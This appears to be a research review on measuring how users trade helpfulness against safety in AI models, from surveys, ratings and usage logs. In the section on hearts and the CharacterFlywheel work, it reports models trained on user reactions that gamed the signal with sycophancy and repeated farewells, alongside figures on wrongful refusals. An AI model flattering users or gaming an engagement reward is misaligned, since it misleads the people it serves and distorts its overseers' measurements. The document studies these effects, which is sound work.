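All of this depends on the satisfaction scale, which can't be determined from a choice model. In the divided population, an assistant's fitted value is 0.8 × helpfulness for one group and 0.8 × helpfulness + 0.8 × safety for the other. People who ignore safety would never look better off than the rest, so protecting the worst-off would mean maximising helpfulness alone. People who choose more consistently also get larger fitted values without necessarily caring more. Stretching one group's scale doesn't change which assistant has the highest geometric mean, but moving its zero point can. Somebody has to decide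 what counts as equally satisfied, and should report that decision along with the rule.

Another approach starts from what each group would accept. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, give each group its own weights on the same objectives and a minimum level of overall reward. Their "consensus" goal is a model that meets every group's minimum or, if none exists, comes as close as possible. Their alternative goal is to minimize the sum of the groups' shortfalls, with larger ones counting more. If both groups in the table needed at least 4, the balanced and cautious assistants would both qualify, and the company would need another reason to choose between them.

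### Learning the rule from past decisions

In *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Harvard tried to infer the rule from a decision-maker's past choices between pairs of options. They start with how much each option benefits each person and which option in each pair the decision-maker preferred. They then look for the value of p, and if necessary the weight on each person, that best explains those choices.

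In the table above, the bold assistant comes first for any p above about 0.6, which includes the average rule. The balanced assistant comes first when p is between about −1.5 and 0.6, so a manager who chose it over both others would have narrowed p to that range. A manager who chose the cautious assistant would have shown only that p is below about −1.5, which covers everything from a strong concern for equality to considering only the worst-off.

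Pardeshi and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people if their weights are known. If the weights are unknown, it grows slightly faster than the number of people, so working with a few groups requires far fewer comparisons than working with thousands of individuals. Random mistakes raise the bound, which is four times as high when a quarter of the recorded decisions are wrong.

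Pardeshi and colleagues tested their method using a US food-donation charity. Earlier research had estimated how 18 people involved with the charity, including donors, volunteers and staff, valued sending food to each of hundreds of organisations. Pardeshi and colleagues then simulated decisions using a known rule. Their method recovered the weights on the 18 people more accurately when there were more comparisons and less noise. It was less reliable at recovering p when p was negative, probably because changing a negative p has little effect on the predicted decisions.

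The test shows that the calculation works, but it can't show whether real managers follow a consistent rule, because the charity's staff did not make those decisions. The method also treats the benefits to each person as known, when in practice they would be estimates with errors. A rule learned from past decisions describes what the decision-maker did, so if a company had always neglected a small group of users, the method would learn to neglect them too.

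*Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) describes two ways to put off choosing a single rule. One is to prepare a small portfolio of models so that, for almost any value of the exponent p, at least one model is close to the best available. People can then compare the models themselves instead of arguing about p. The other is to learn a collection of reward models that disagree in the same proportions as people do, so if 30% of raters prefer one answer to another, 30% of the reward models should too.

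The second method doesn't require rater identities, but this limits what it can measure. On a break-even pair, a 50% split could come from two groups with rates of 0 and 1, or from a single group with a rate of one half whose members choose almost at random. Both would satisfy the matching condition, but the two groups might want different assistants, while one assistant would suit the single group.

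## Comparing what people say they value with what they rate highly

Estimating exchange rates requires scored answers, conflict pairs and repeated choices from hundreds of people. A survey asking users how much they care about helpfulness and safety would take far less work. Importance ratings aren't exchange rates, but they could still replace much of that work if the people who say they care most about safety also give it the most weight when they rate answers.

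### The PRISM dataset

In PRISM, the same people said what they value in a survey and then rated answers, so the two can be compared directly. The participants were 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers recruited in late 2023, including samples matched to the US and UK populations by age, gender and ethnicity. Each person moved sliders to show how strongly they agreed that an AI model should, for example, produce "factual and informative responses". The software hid the resulting numbers so that people wouldn't anchor on their earlier ones.

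Most people then held about six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of the 21 models answered the opening message, and the person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The conversation continued with the top-rated model. Afterwards, the person rated how well the top-rated answer had done on the attributes from the survey and how much each attribute had mattered to the choice, then wrote feedback in their own words. Participants got no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so their ratings reflect their own trade-offs.

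*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* reports that people's survey answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices. The models were told to respond in 50 words or fewer, partly to stop length from influencing the ratings. Participants scored only the winning response on separate attributes, so PRISM lacks the scores for both responses that a researcher would need to estimate an exchange rate between safety and helpfulness.

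### What earned high ratings

Chen and colleagues studied this gap using 29,347 answers rated by 1,396 of the participants. They examined seven attributes from the survey: helpfulness, factuality, fluency, safety, creativity, diversity of viewpoints and fit with the person's own values. For each, they defined a text proxy, a quantity that a program can calculate from an answer's wording. The proxy for factuality was the number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words, and the proxy for safety was a count of phrases such as "consult a" and "be careful". They also measured five features that the survey hadn't covered, including length.

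They then fitted a regression of the ratings on all twelve features, comparing only answers to the same message and controlling for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen. It predicts a score instead of a choice, so its weights are in rating points.

| Feature | Survey attribute it stands for | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
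| Relevance to the request | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Fluency | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases | Safety | +0.05 |
| Refusal language | None | −2.14 |

By these weights, an answer with one standard deviation more refusal language would need to be about 0.4 standard deviations longer to make up for the lost points. This ratio is an exchange rate between two features of a text, not between two values. Some of the weight on length may reflect perceived factuality, since people perceived longer answers as more factual. The figure also comes from very short answers (median 57 words), so it shouldn't be applied to the much longer answers that assistants often give.

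The five features missing from the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven proxies did. This could mean that people say they want facts and safety but reward length and formatting, or that the proxies measure facts and safety poorly.

### Three ways to measure the same attribute

To tell these apart, Chen and colleagues tested whether people who gave an attribute higher priority also rewarded it more. Most people put most of the sliders near the top, so the researchers used relative priorities: they subtracted each person's average rating and divided by the spread of that person's ratings. They measured each attribute in three ways:

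- The text proxy is the single feature described above.
- The "lens composite" is a weighted sum of all twelve features. The weights reflect how well each feature predicts participants' scores for the winning answer on that attribute.
- The aggregate profile is the average score that other participants gave, on that attribute, to the model that wrote the answer.

They built the second and third measures from half of the participants and applied them to the other half, so no participant's own scores affected the measure used for them.

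| Measure of the attribute | Average increase in its weight, in rating points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Lens composite | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Aggregate profile | 0.85 | 0.23 |

Each figure shows how much more weight people gave an attribute if they placed it one standard deviation higher among their priorities. People who put a relatively high priority on safety gave higher ratings to models that others found safe, but they did not reliably give higher ratings to answers with more caution phrases.

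The mismatch makes sense because caution phrases had almost no association with how safe people thought an answer was (−0.01 on a standardised scale). The word list would count "consult a pharmacist" as caution but miss "ask a pharmacist first". The count of figures and capitalised words had a similarly weak association with perceived factuality (0.01), while length reached 0.09. People who moved the safety slider were presumably thinking of answers that seemed safe to them, which the word list didn't measure.

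The 0.85 could simply reflect overall quality, because models that do well on one attribute tend to do well on the others (the seven profiles had an average correlation of 0.92 across the 21 models). But when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, the average effect was −0.06, compared with 0.93 for the correct pairing when they tested profiles alone. After they removed the quality common to all seven profiles, an effect of 0.29 remained, so priorities do carry some information about specific attributes.

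Noise shrinks a measure's estimated weight, which probably explains part of the gap between 0.00 and 0.85. A profile averages many people's scores, while the lens composites correlated with new participants' perceptions at only 0.01 to 0.12. A profile also describes a whole model, so it can't show which of two answers from the same model is safer. And 0.85 points is a small effect, since the best and worst answers to a message were typically 52 points apart. The researchers added the comparison of the three measures after writing their analysis plan. Their planned test, which used only the text proxies, found no clear effect.

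### What people asked for in their own words

Participants often brought up length in their written feedback, although no slider covered it. Using word patterns, Chen and colleagues found that 7% of participants asked for shorter answers at least once and 24% asked for longer or more detailed ones. For each conversation, they calculated the share of the person's other conversations with a request for shorter answers, minus the share with a request for longer ones.

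People who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight. The fitted weight differs by 6.16 rating points between someone who never mentioned length and someone who asked for shorter answers every time, enough to cancel the average weight of 5.56. Counting only requests from earlier conversations reduced the difference to 3.50 points. People's relative priorities among the seven attributes did not detectably predict how much weight they gave length.

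The word patterns missed about four in five requests, and roughly a quarter of the texts they flagged contained none, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Oddly, a request had no detectable link with the ratings in the same conversation. Each conversation has at most four rated opening answers, which may be too few to show a link. It may also be that people complain about length mainly when the answer they liked best was too long.

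People who said they chose an answer because it was factual usually also scored it as factual, but the reasons people gave were only weakly related to an answer's length or any other measured feature. Researchers who want to know whether raters reward length therefore have to measure the answers' length.

### Real differences and unreliable individual estimates

People also differed from each other in lasting ways. Chen and colleagues estimated that the weight people put on length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people, both relative to the spread of each person's ratings. If the weights follow a normal curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. When the researchers simulated data in which everyone had the same lasting weight, the evidence of differences was never nearly as strong as in the real data.

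Yet when they randomly split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights separately for each half, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. A typical half contained three conversations, or about eleven ratings. In simulations where people's weights differed by exactly the estimated amount, the two estimates of the length weight still correlated at only 0.044. This implies that the noise in each half has about 22 times the variance of the real differences between people. If noise falls in proportion to the amount of data, it would take around 65 conversations to measure someone's length weight with a reliability of 0.5.

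Estimating how much people vary in the weight they give a value is much easier than estimating any one person's weight. Someone who tosses each of 1,000 coins six times can tell from the number of lopsided results that some coins are biased, but not which ones.

Chen and colleagues tested whether personal information helps predict which of two answers a person would rate higher. A pooled model with no personal information was right for 65.8% of pairs.

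| Change to the pooled model | Effect on accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add the person's written feedback from other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add the person's liking for particular models | +0.13 |
| Add the person's own feature weights | −0.02 |
| Add survey priorities, linked to the text features | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a better pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

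The better pooled model was trained directly on pairs and could fit nonlinear effects and interactions between features. It used the whole population's ratings, while each personal weight was estimated from one person's few conversations.

Knowing someone's exact weights would often not change the prediction of which answer they prefer. A person with a length weight of 0.40 and an average person with 0.23 both prefer the longer of two otherwise equal answers. The higher weight changes the predicted winner only when length competes with other features and the two answers are close. It matters more for predicting how far apart the two answers' ratings will be. Consistent with this, personal weights slightly reduced the error in predicted scores but did not improve the predicted order. *PRISM-X* (2026), which brought back 530 of the participants two years later, also found only marginal gains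 from fine-tuning on individual data.

### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

Sliders give people little room to explain themselves. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) let people describe their preferences freely and compared the descriptions with their choices. First, 267 US adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a certain sum and a chance of a larger one. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them, with their earlier choices available for reference and money at stake. Finally, everyone made 13 new choices, which Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict.

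| Information given to the AI | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The difference of three percentage points matters because the prompt improved on knowing nothing by only six points, and the choices by nine. Two choices were enough to match the prompt if they came from the difficult pairs or from pairs designed to expose common inconsistencies in how people treat risk. Two choices from easy pairs fell short because nearly everyone chooses the same way on those pairs.

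The AI-written prompts did about as well as the choices, so a written prompt can contain most of the information. People's own prompts left some of it out. They averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's, so the problem may be partly a lack of effort rather than a lack of insight. Choices gave the better predictions for 46% of people, and the prompt did for 28%. Among those for whom the method made a difference, 56% picked the one that worked better for them, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

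Choices between lotteries are unusually informative because it is clear exactly how the options differ. If a rater chose between two answers about ibuprofen, the AI would first have to infer whether the rater was responding to the dose, the warning or the tone. People also find it hard to describe their attitudes to risk, whereas almost anyone can write "keep it short".

In *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), 60 readers answered a survey about their tastes in creative writing and then chose between 100 pairs of short passages. A model trained on a reader's own choices predicted 76% of that reader's other choices, while the best model that used survey answers predicted 62%. The comparison favours the first model, because Chung and colleagues trained it for ten rounds and kept the round that did best on the ten pairs used to test it. The best of ten independent rounds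 of random guessing would score about 74%, although real training rounds are not independent. A logistic regression on each reader's own choices, which had no such advantage, scored 62%, the same as the best survey model. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that readers' choices predict their other choices better than a survey does.

### Self-knowledge, measurement and context

People can know rather well how much weight they give to different attributes when they choose, so poor self-knowledge may not explain the gap between what they say they value and what they rate highly. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes or films described by nine attributes in a table, then report how much each attribute had mattered. Their reports correlated with the weights fitted to their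 choices at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists who had read a description of the studies of homes expected a correlation of only 0.44.

About half of the participants in the studies of homes had based their choices on a single attribute, which is easy to report. But leaving them out lowered the correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82. Observers who saw the same choices and earned money for guessing the weights correctly were less accurate than the people who had made the choices.

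These conditions were much more favorable to self-reports than PRISM's. The attributes were on the screen, people described choices they had just made, and the researchers had 100 choices from each person to compare with the report. Morris and colleagues warn that people may find it harder to notice what influences them when nobody spells out the attributes. PRISM participants rated the importance of safety before seeing any answers, and then had to decide for themselves how safe each answer was.

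Some preferences might be difficult for anyone to put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared models that learned directly from texts with models restricted to criteria that can be written down. They estimate that written criteria capture at least 85% of shared preferences in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and 61–85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The figures are for collective verdicts such as votes and prizes, and AI systems searched for the criteria. The results suggest that words can convey much of what people reward, but not that a typical user would find the right words.

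People's stated priorities had no average relation to text proxies in PRISM, but the same priorities did relate to other people's perceptions. Poor measurement therefore explains the lack of a relation in PRISM better than people not knowing what they value. The comparison can't show whether the perceptions were better-matched measures or less noisy ones. To separate the two, researchers would need independent raters to score every answer on every attribute, as in the HelpSteer collections.

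Even accurate general priorities may predict individual ratings badly, because the weight people give a value changes with context. The weight on length was 1.68 points higher in controversial conversations than in unguided ones, and it also rose with the length of the request. Apart from these patterns, the weight varied about as much between one person's conversations as between people. A single slider for safety has the same problem, since it has to cover both questions about ibuprofen and requests for birthday poems.

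The evidence suggests that PRISM shows no link between stated values and ratings mainly because of measurement. Context and short histories also appear to limit predictions for individuals. Difficulty in finding the right words matters more in the lottery experiment, where the AI could see the options exactly and a longer AI-written prompt nearly closed the gap.

### When to ask directly

Asking people directly works better than inferring their preferences from ratings when they can easily see and name the property, such as length, lists or a formal tone. Asking "Would you like shorter answers?" takes seconds, while estimating the same preference from one person's ratings could take dozens of conversations. The evidence from PRISM comes from spontaneous comments, not answers to direct questions, so a company should still check whether such answers predict later choices.

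Questions are also useful when people's choices give no information about a value, for example when none of the available answers draws on religious faith. A handful of choices also can't distinguish someone who refuses to trade safety for helpfulness from someone who would do so for a large enough gain, but asking people why they always pick the safer answer might.

Asking people to state their weights isn't precise enough to estimate an exchange rate between two broad values, even if they know themselves well. In the studies of homes, reported weights differed from the fitted ones by about 0.13 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose someone's true weights are 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety. If she overstates one by 0.13 and understates the other by the same amount, the ratio of her safety weight to her helpfulness weight comes out as 0.29 or 0.79 instead of 0.5.

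A company that can ask each user only five questions would do better to show them five varied conflict pairs and ask which answer they prefer in each. Five choices are too few to learn much about any one user, but choices from a thousand users would give a usable pooled rate.

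## Extracting preferences from ordinary use

Asking a thousand users to judge five conflict pairs each would interrupt all of them. Assistants' logs already contain millions of unprompted reactions, but before these can be used as preferences, the responses must be labeled as good or as better than another response. Each kind of signal needs a different method for converting it into a label.

### Follow-up messages

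When the woman with the sore back got the cautious answer B and wrote back "so how much can I take?", her message became part of the log. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT:

| Type of message | Share of user messages |
|---|---|
| Opening request | 27.07% |
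| New request | 40.40% |
| New attempt with feedback | 26.51% |
| New attempt without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

After the fifth turn, new attempts with feedback made up 83% of messages. This category includes messages that add a detail to the request as well as complaints.

The amount of feedback found in a log depends heavily on how feedback is defined. Without the opening requests, Jin and colleagues' figure is 36% of follow-up messages. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used a stricter definition on the same collection and found criticism in 17% of follow-ups, praise in 1% and neither in 82%. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 34 WildChat conversations and marked 30 of the 34 second messages as feedback, although these conversations were longer than average. Complaints also outnumber praise in the WildFeedback dataset,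 by 12% to 5% according to *DRIFT* (2025). Users can also be dissatisfied without saying so. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), users' own reports of what they were thinking revealed more dissatisfaction than their messages did.

Jin and colleagues turn a complaint into a training pair as follows:

1. A language model reads the original answer and the follow-up message, then writes a new answer that takes the message into account.
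2. A reward model scores both answers. The researchers discard the pair if the new answer scores lower, and also remove pairs of low overall quality.
3. In the remaining pairs, the rewrite counts as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one.
4. The researchers train the assistant on these pairs with DPO, adding a short summary of what each user seems to like, based on that person's earlier conversations.

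They trained a small Llama model this way and had OpenAI's o3 compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The trained model won 52.0% of comparisons, up from 32.5% before training. But a version trained on rewrites that ignored the feedback won 46.3%, so the users' messages account for only about six of the twenty points gained. The reward model's filter mattered more. In one comparison, the gain was 23.4 points with the filter and 2.5 without it. Ten human judges also preferred the trained model to the original Llama model in 72.6% of comparisons.

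These pairs are less like a real choice between two answers than they appear. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, Jin and colleagues had Llama write new versions of all the assistant's messages. The user therefore saw neither answer in the pair and had complained about ChatGPT's original answer.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint is useful for training. GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that had drawn complaints, once from the request alone and once with the complaint in view. They then trained two small models on each set of rewrites and tested them on MT-Bench, which has short questions written by researchers, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. With complaints from WildChat, the scores were:

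| Test | Model | Trained on rewrites without the complaint | Trained on rewrites using the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench | Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench | Vicuna | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| WildBench | Mistral | 51.66 | 31.80 |

Using the complaints helped with short questions and hurt with long ones. Complaints from LMSYS, a collection of conversations from a site for comparing chatbots, helped one of the two models on short questions and neither on long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that long requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely. Another of their results fits this explanation. LMSYS rewrites that used the complaint beat the others only 19% of the time when a reward model judged them by the first request alone, and 48% of the time when it also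 saw the complaint.

Some complaints come from a new wish rather than a fault in the answer. If the woman asks about the dose only after reading answer B, a rewrite that includes the dose suits her, but that doesn't mean everyone who asks about ibuprofen wants less caution.

Finding the complaints is also difficult. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback in conversations where Liu and colleagues had labelled every message by hand, and 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback. Current models would probably do better.

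### Labels without pairs

Peng and colleagues use a language model to grade the user's satisfaction with each answer, without inventing a second answer to compare it with. The model reads the user's follow-up and assigns a grade from 1 for rejection to 4 for clear satisfaction. The researchers leave out follow-ups that show neither satisfaction nor dissatisfaction and train a reward model to predict the grade, using a method similar to ordered logistic regression.

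Users often complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request, so Peng and colleagues used a language model to find such complaints and correct the labels. This changed about 572 of the 186,000 labels, or 0.3%. When they trained the reward model without the correction, its accuracy at preferring a refusal when refusing was right fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. The language model that judged which refusals were justified therefore had more influence on the balance between helpfulness and safety than most of the users did.

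*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that trains a model on users' replies, without pairs or grades. The model calculates how likely each word of its answer was, then recalculates given the user's reply. In one example, a user asks for only YES or NO, gets "YES, water is wet" and objects. The objection makes the words after "YES" less likely, so training discourages them. The method identifies precisely which words to change, but it relies on the model's interpretation of the objection.

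### Side-by-side choices

ChatGPT occasionally shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. This produces a real choice between two known responses, but people may click at random to get on with their work. A company can't easily check for random clicking by using questions with known answers, because users write their own questions.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from different models, one of them better than the other. Careful users should pick the better model's answers more often than careless ones do:

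P(user picks A) = 1/2 + attentiveness × (m − 1/2)

Here m is the share of comparisons in which a fully attentive user would pick model A. Attentiveness runs from 0, for a user who picks at random, to 1, for a fully attentive user. If m is 0.74 and a user picks A in 31 of 50 comparisons, or 62%, her estimated attentiveness is (0.62 − 0.5) / (0.74 − 0.5) = 0.5. This is a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.29.

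To improve on such estimates, Cai and Li use an algorithm called expectation-maximisation. Like the algorithm that sorts raters into groups, it alternates between two steps. It estimates each person's attentiveness, then refits how attentiveness varies across all users. The choices alone can't determine both m and attentiveness, because a user picks A 60% of the time if they are fully attentive and m is 0.6, but also if their attentiveness is 0.2 and m is 1. Cai and Li therefore suggest having experts label a few dozen pairs to estimate m. An error in m changes everyone's estimated attentiveness but hardly affects how users rank, so a company can still drop the least attentive fifth.

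Dropping that fifth helped in simulations with 400 users who made 50 choices each. In the four main tests, models trained on the remaining choices beat the starting model 64–73% of the time, compared with 58–67% for models trained on all the choices. When both answers came from the same model, filtering made no difference. A reward model made the attentive users' choices, so it is still unknown how well the method works on real people.

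The method has a serious flaw for estimating exchange rates, because it can make an unusual preference look like carelessness. Suppose model A tends to write answers like the fuller ibuprofen answer and model B answers like the cautious one. In the divided population, the half who ignore safety pick A 83% of the time, and the half who weigh safety and helpfulness equally pick A 69% of the time. If m is the overall average of 76%, the people who care about safety get an estimated attentiveness of only 0.73, though they choose just as carefully as the others. Filtering by attentiveness would remove more of them and lower the estimated value of safety. Cai and Li mention grouping users by their requests, and a company would also need to group them by their values. A safer test of attention uses pairs in which one answer is better on every attribute.

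### Hearts

Users of Meta's AI assistant can press on a message and add a heart, and about 0.1% of messages receive one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained on these hearts. The researchers chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. When the share of first-day messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a new user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

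The researchers collected a million examples, each with up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, and labelled a response 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't. They chose the examples so that 10% had hearts. They then trained a reward model to predict the probability of a heart. In tests on later conversations, 85% of the time the model gave a response with a heart a higher score than one without.

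Han and colleagues tested whether these predictions could guide decisions about new models by scoring ten candidate models on the same 10,000 prompts. They compared the average scores with the change in hearts when each model went live and found a correlation of 0.95. With only ten models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation. However, none of the ten had been trained to earn hearts, and a prediction can fail once a model learns to exploit it.

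They then trained three versions of a large Llama model. All three weighted a helpfulness reward at 0.7 and a safety reward at 0.3, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
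| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is convincing, with an interval from about 19% to 37%. The interval for the smaller rise runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and even that is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one person may have sent several. The percentages Han and colleagues give for the falls in helpfulness, 4% and 16%, mean little because a reward score has no natural zero.

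The heart-trained models became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The models also learned to say goodbye, because people often add a heart as they leave. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to have a heart. The version with the highest weight overused phrases such as "bye, sending love!" and sometimes answered gibberish with one farewell after another. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Answer length barely changed, so checking for longer answers would not have revealed these changes.

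A heart also comes without a rejected alternative. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset on helpfulness and kept one answer from each, labelled as the winner or the loser. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than one trained on full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data. This is encouraging, but the single labels still came from people who had compared two answers. With hearts, 999 of every 1,000 answers get no reaction, and most users who leave none are not expressing a dislike. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes the same problem with copying, since a satisfied user may have no reason to copy an answer.

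### Why one team stopped optimising for reactions

Another Meta team built AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), they report on 15 successive versions. They trained separate models to predict five signals: whether the user would continue within ten minutes, add a heart, give a thumbs-up, give a thumbs-down or write a comment. Predictions of continuing and of a thumbs-up agreed well with the team's main reward model, which had learned from trained annotators' comparisons. Even so, the team decided against using reinforcement learning to maximise the predicted signals, for four reasons:

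- Users often ignore an early clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows. A model trained on thumbs therefore favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to react at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues connect this with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative labels differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and making images. A model can predict the label from the activity without judging the answer.
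- The predictions depend too much on how satisfied the user already seemed earlier in the conversation.

The last two problems arise because the data aren't paired. When a user compares two answers, the activity, the user's mood and the type of request are the same for both, so their effects cancel out. With a reaction to a single answer, there is no second answer to cancel them. Han and colleagues' test with Anthropic's data couldn't reveal this because they picked one answer at random from every pair, which gave each type of request about as many preferred answers as rejected ones.

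Nie and colleagues also cite the failure of their twelfth version. A reward model trained on user traffic scored it above the previous version 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%, while one trained on internal traffic did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. This shows the danger of optimizing any learned reward too strongly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reactions, which were at most a secondary part of the reward. The four biases are the better argument against relying on reactions. The team now uses predictions of whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only as extra scores for ranking candidate answers when choosing fine-tuning examples.

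### Return visits and purchases

A return visit is even weaker evidence about a particular answer, because it may follow dozens of them. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 outcomes after each message from Ash, a mental health chatbot, including whether the user would return, agree, complain or report an insight. Language models had identified most of these outcomes in the users' later messages, and the rest came from the logs.

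In simulated conversations, the researchers used different combinations of these predictions to pick the best of four candidate answers at each turn. They then used a separate model to estimate how many users would return.

| Basis for picking answers | Rise in predicted return rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Predicted return alone | 0.78 |
| 17 signals, weighted by their link with returning | 1.41 |
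| User agreement alone | 1.47 |
| 26 signals, weighted by hand | 1.54 |

Candidate answers hardly differed in predicted return, so that signal gave little guidance. Picking answers that users would agree with worked almost as well as the full combination. However, the simulated users then wrote shorter messages, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as disclosing less. They trained the live chatbot using the 26 hand-weighted signals. In a three-week test with about 6,700 users in each group, the share returning after a week rose by 2.6 percentage points. The weights reflect the researchers' judgement about what is good for users, so the ratios between them aren't the users' exchange rates.

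Purchases are easier to interpret. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, used logs from shopping assistants, which return a list of products for each search. They rewarded the assistant for giving a high rank to the product the customer eventually bought. They also sorted follow-up messages into four useful types, such as criticism and comparisons between products, and discarded a fifth, in which the customer changed the subject or gave up.

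Other behaviour can indicate satisfaction or dissatisfaction, depending on the context. Someone who leaves a search page quickly may have found the answer or lost patience. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) studies Google-style AI summaries of search results. It trains a model to classify each signal as evidence for or against satisfaction before predicting an overall score.

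### What each signal could say about an exchange rate

Estimating an exchange rate takes two responses, a choice between them and attribute scores for both. No signal comes with all of these.

| Signal | What is missing | What it could show once the gaps are filled |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up message | A second answer that the user saw, and attribute scores | Which quality the user found lacking |
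| Side-by-side choice | Attribute scores | An exchange rate between values |
| Heart or thumb | A second answer, and attribute scores | How each attribute changes the chance of a reaction |
| Return visit | A second answer, attribute scores, and which answer mattered | Which qualities of whole conversations go with returning |
| Purchase | Scores for the assistant's answers | An exchange rate between product features, such as price and quality |

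Side-by-side choices need the least work. People or a language model can score both answers for helpfulness and safety, and the usual regression then estimates the rate at which users trade one for the other. Scorers shouldn't be shown which answer won, and people should check a sample of any scores from a language model.

When a model rewrites an answer using the user's follow-up message, the original and the rewrite resemble a preference pair, but the rewrite is always labeled as the better one. If the rewrite scores two points higher than the original on helpfulness and one point lower on safety, the label implies that the user accepted this trade, although nobody offered it to her. An exchange rate fitted to such pairs would mostly reflect what the rewriting model tends to change and which rewrites pass the filter. Showing both versions to users or raters and asking which they prefer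 would provide real choices.

A researcher could score single responses and use a logistic regression to predict which ones received a heart, comparing only responses to similar requests. Because hearts are so rare, p(1 − p) is only about 0.001, compared with 0.2 for the comparisons in the running example. A standard error of 0.05 would therefore require scoring about 780,000 randomly chosen messages instead of 3,900. Scoring equal numbers of messages with and without hearts would require far fewer, and would change the regression's constant but not its weights. If the weights and the spread of scores were the same as in the running example, about 3,900 scored messages would be enough, and the 1,950 with hearts would come from roughly two million messages. The result would be the rate at which helpfulness and safety substitute for each other in earning hearts, which may differ from the rate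 at which people would trade them.

Randomly assigning users to different models, as Meta did, also provides an alternative for comparison, though for groups instead of individuals. In Meta's test, hearts rose by 28% while the average helpfulness score fell and safety violations increased. A regression on those two attributes alone would suggest that users dislike helpfulness, safety or both. More likely, they responded to the cheerful tone, which neither score was meant to measure.

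## Testing whether usage data can replace ratings

Usage signals can replace ratings for estimating an exchange rate only if both sources give the same rate. To test this, a researcher scores the answers from both sources on the same attributes, fits the same regression to each and compares the ratios of the weights. In the running example, ratings give weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, so a point of safety is worth half a point of helpfulness. Suppose side-by-side choices in the company's app give weights of 0.4 and 0.2. Both weights are half as large because people in the app choose less consistently than paid raters, but the exchange rate is still 0.5.

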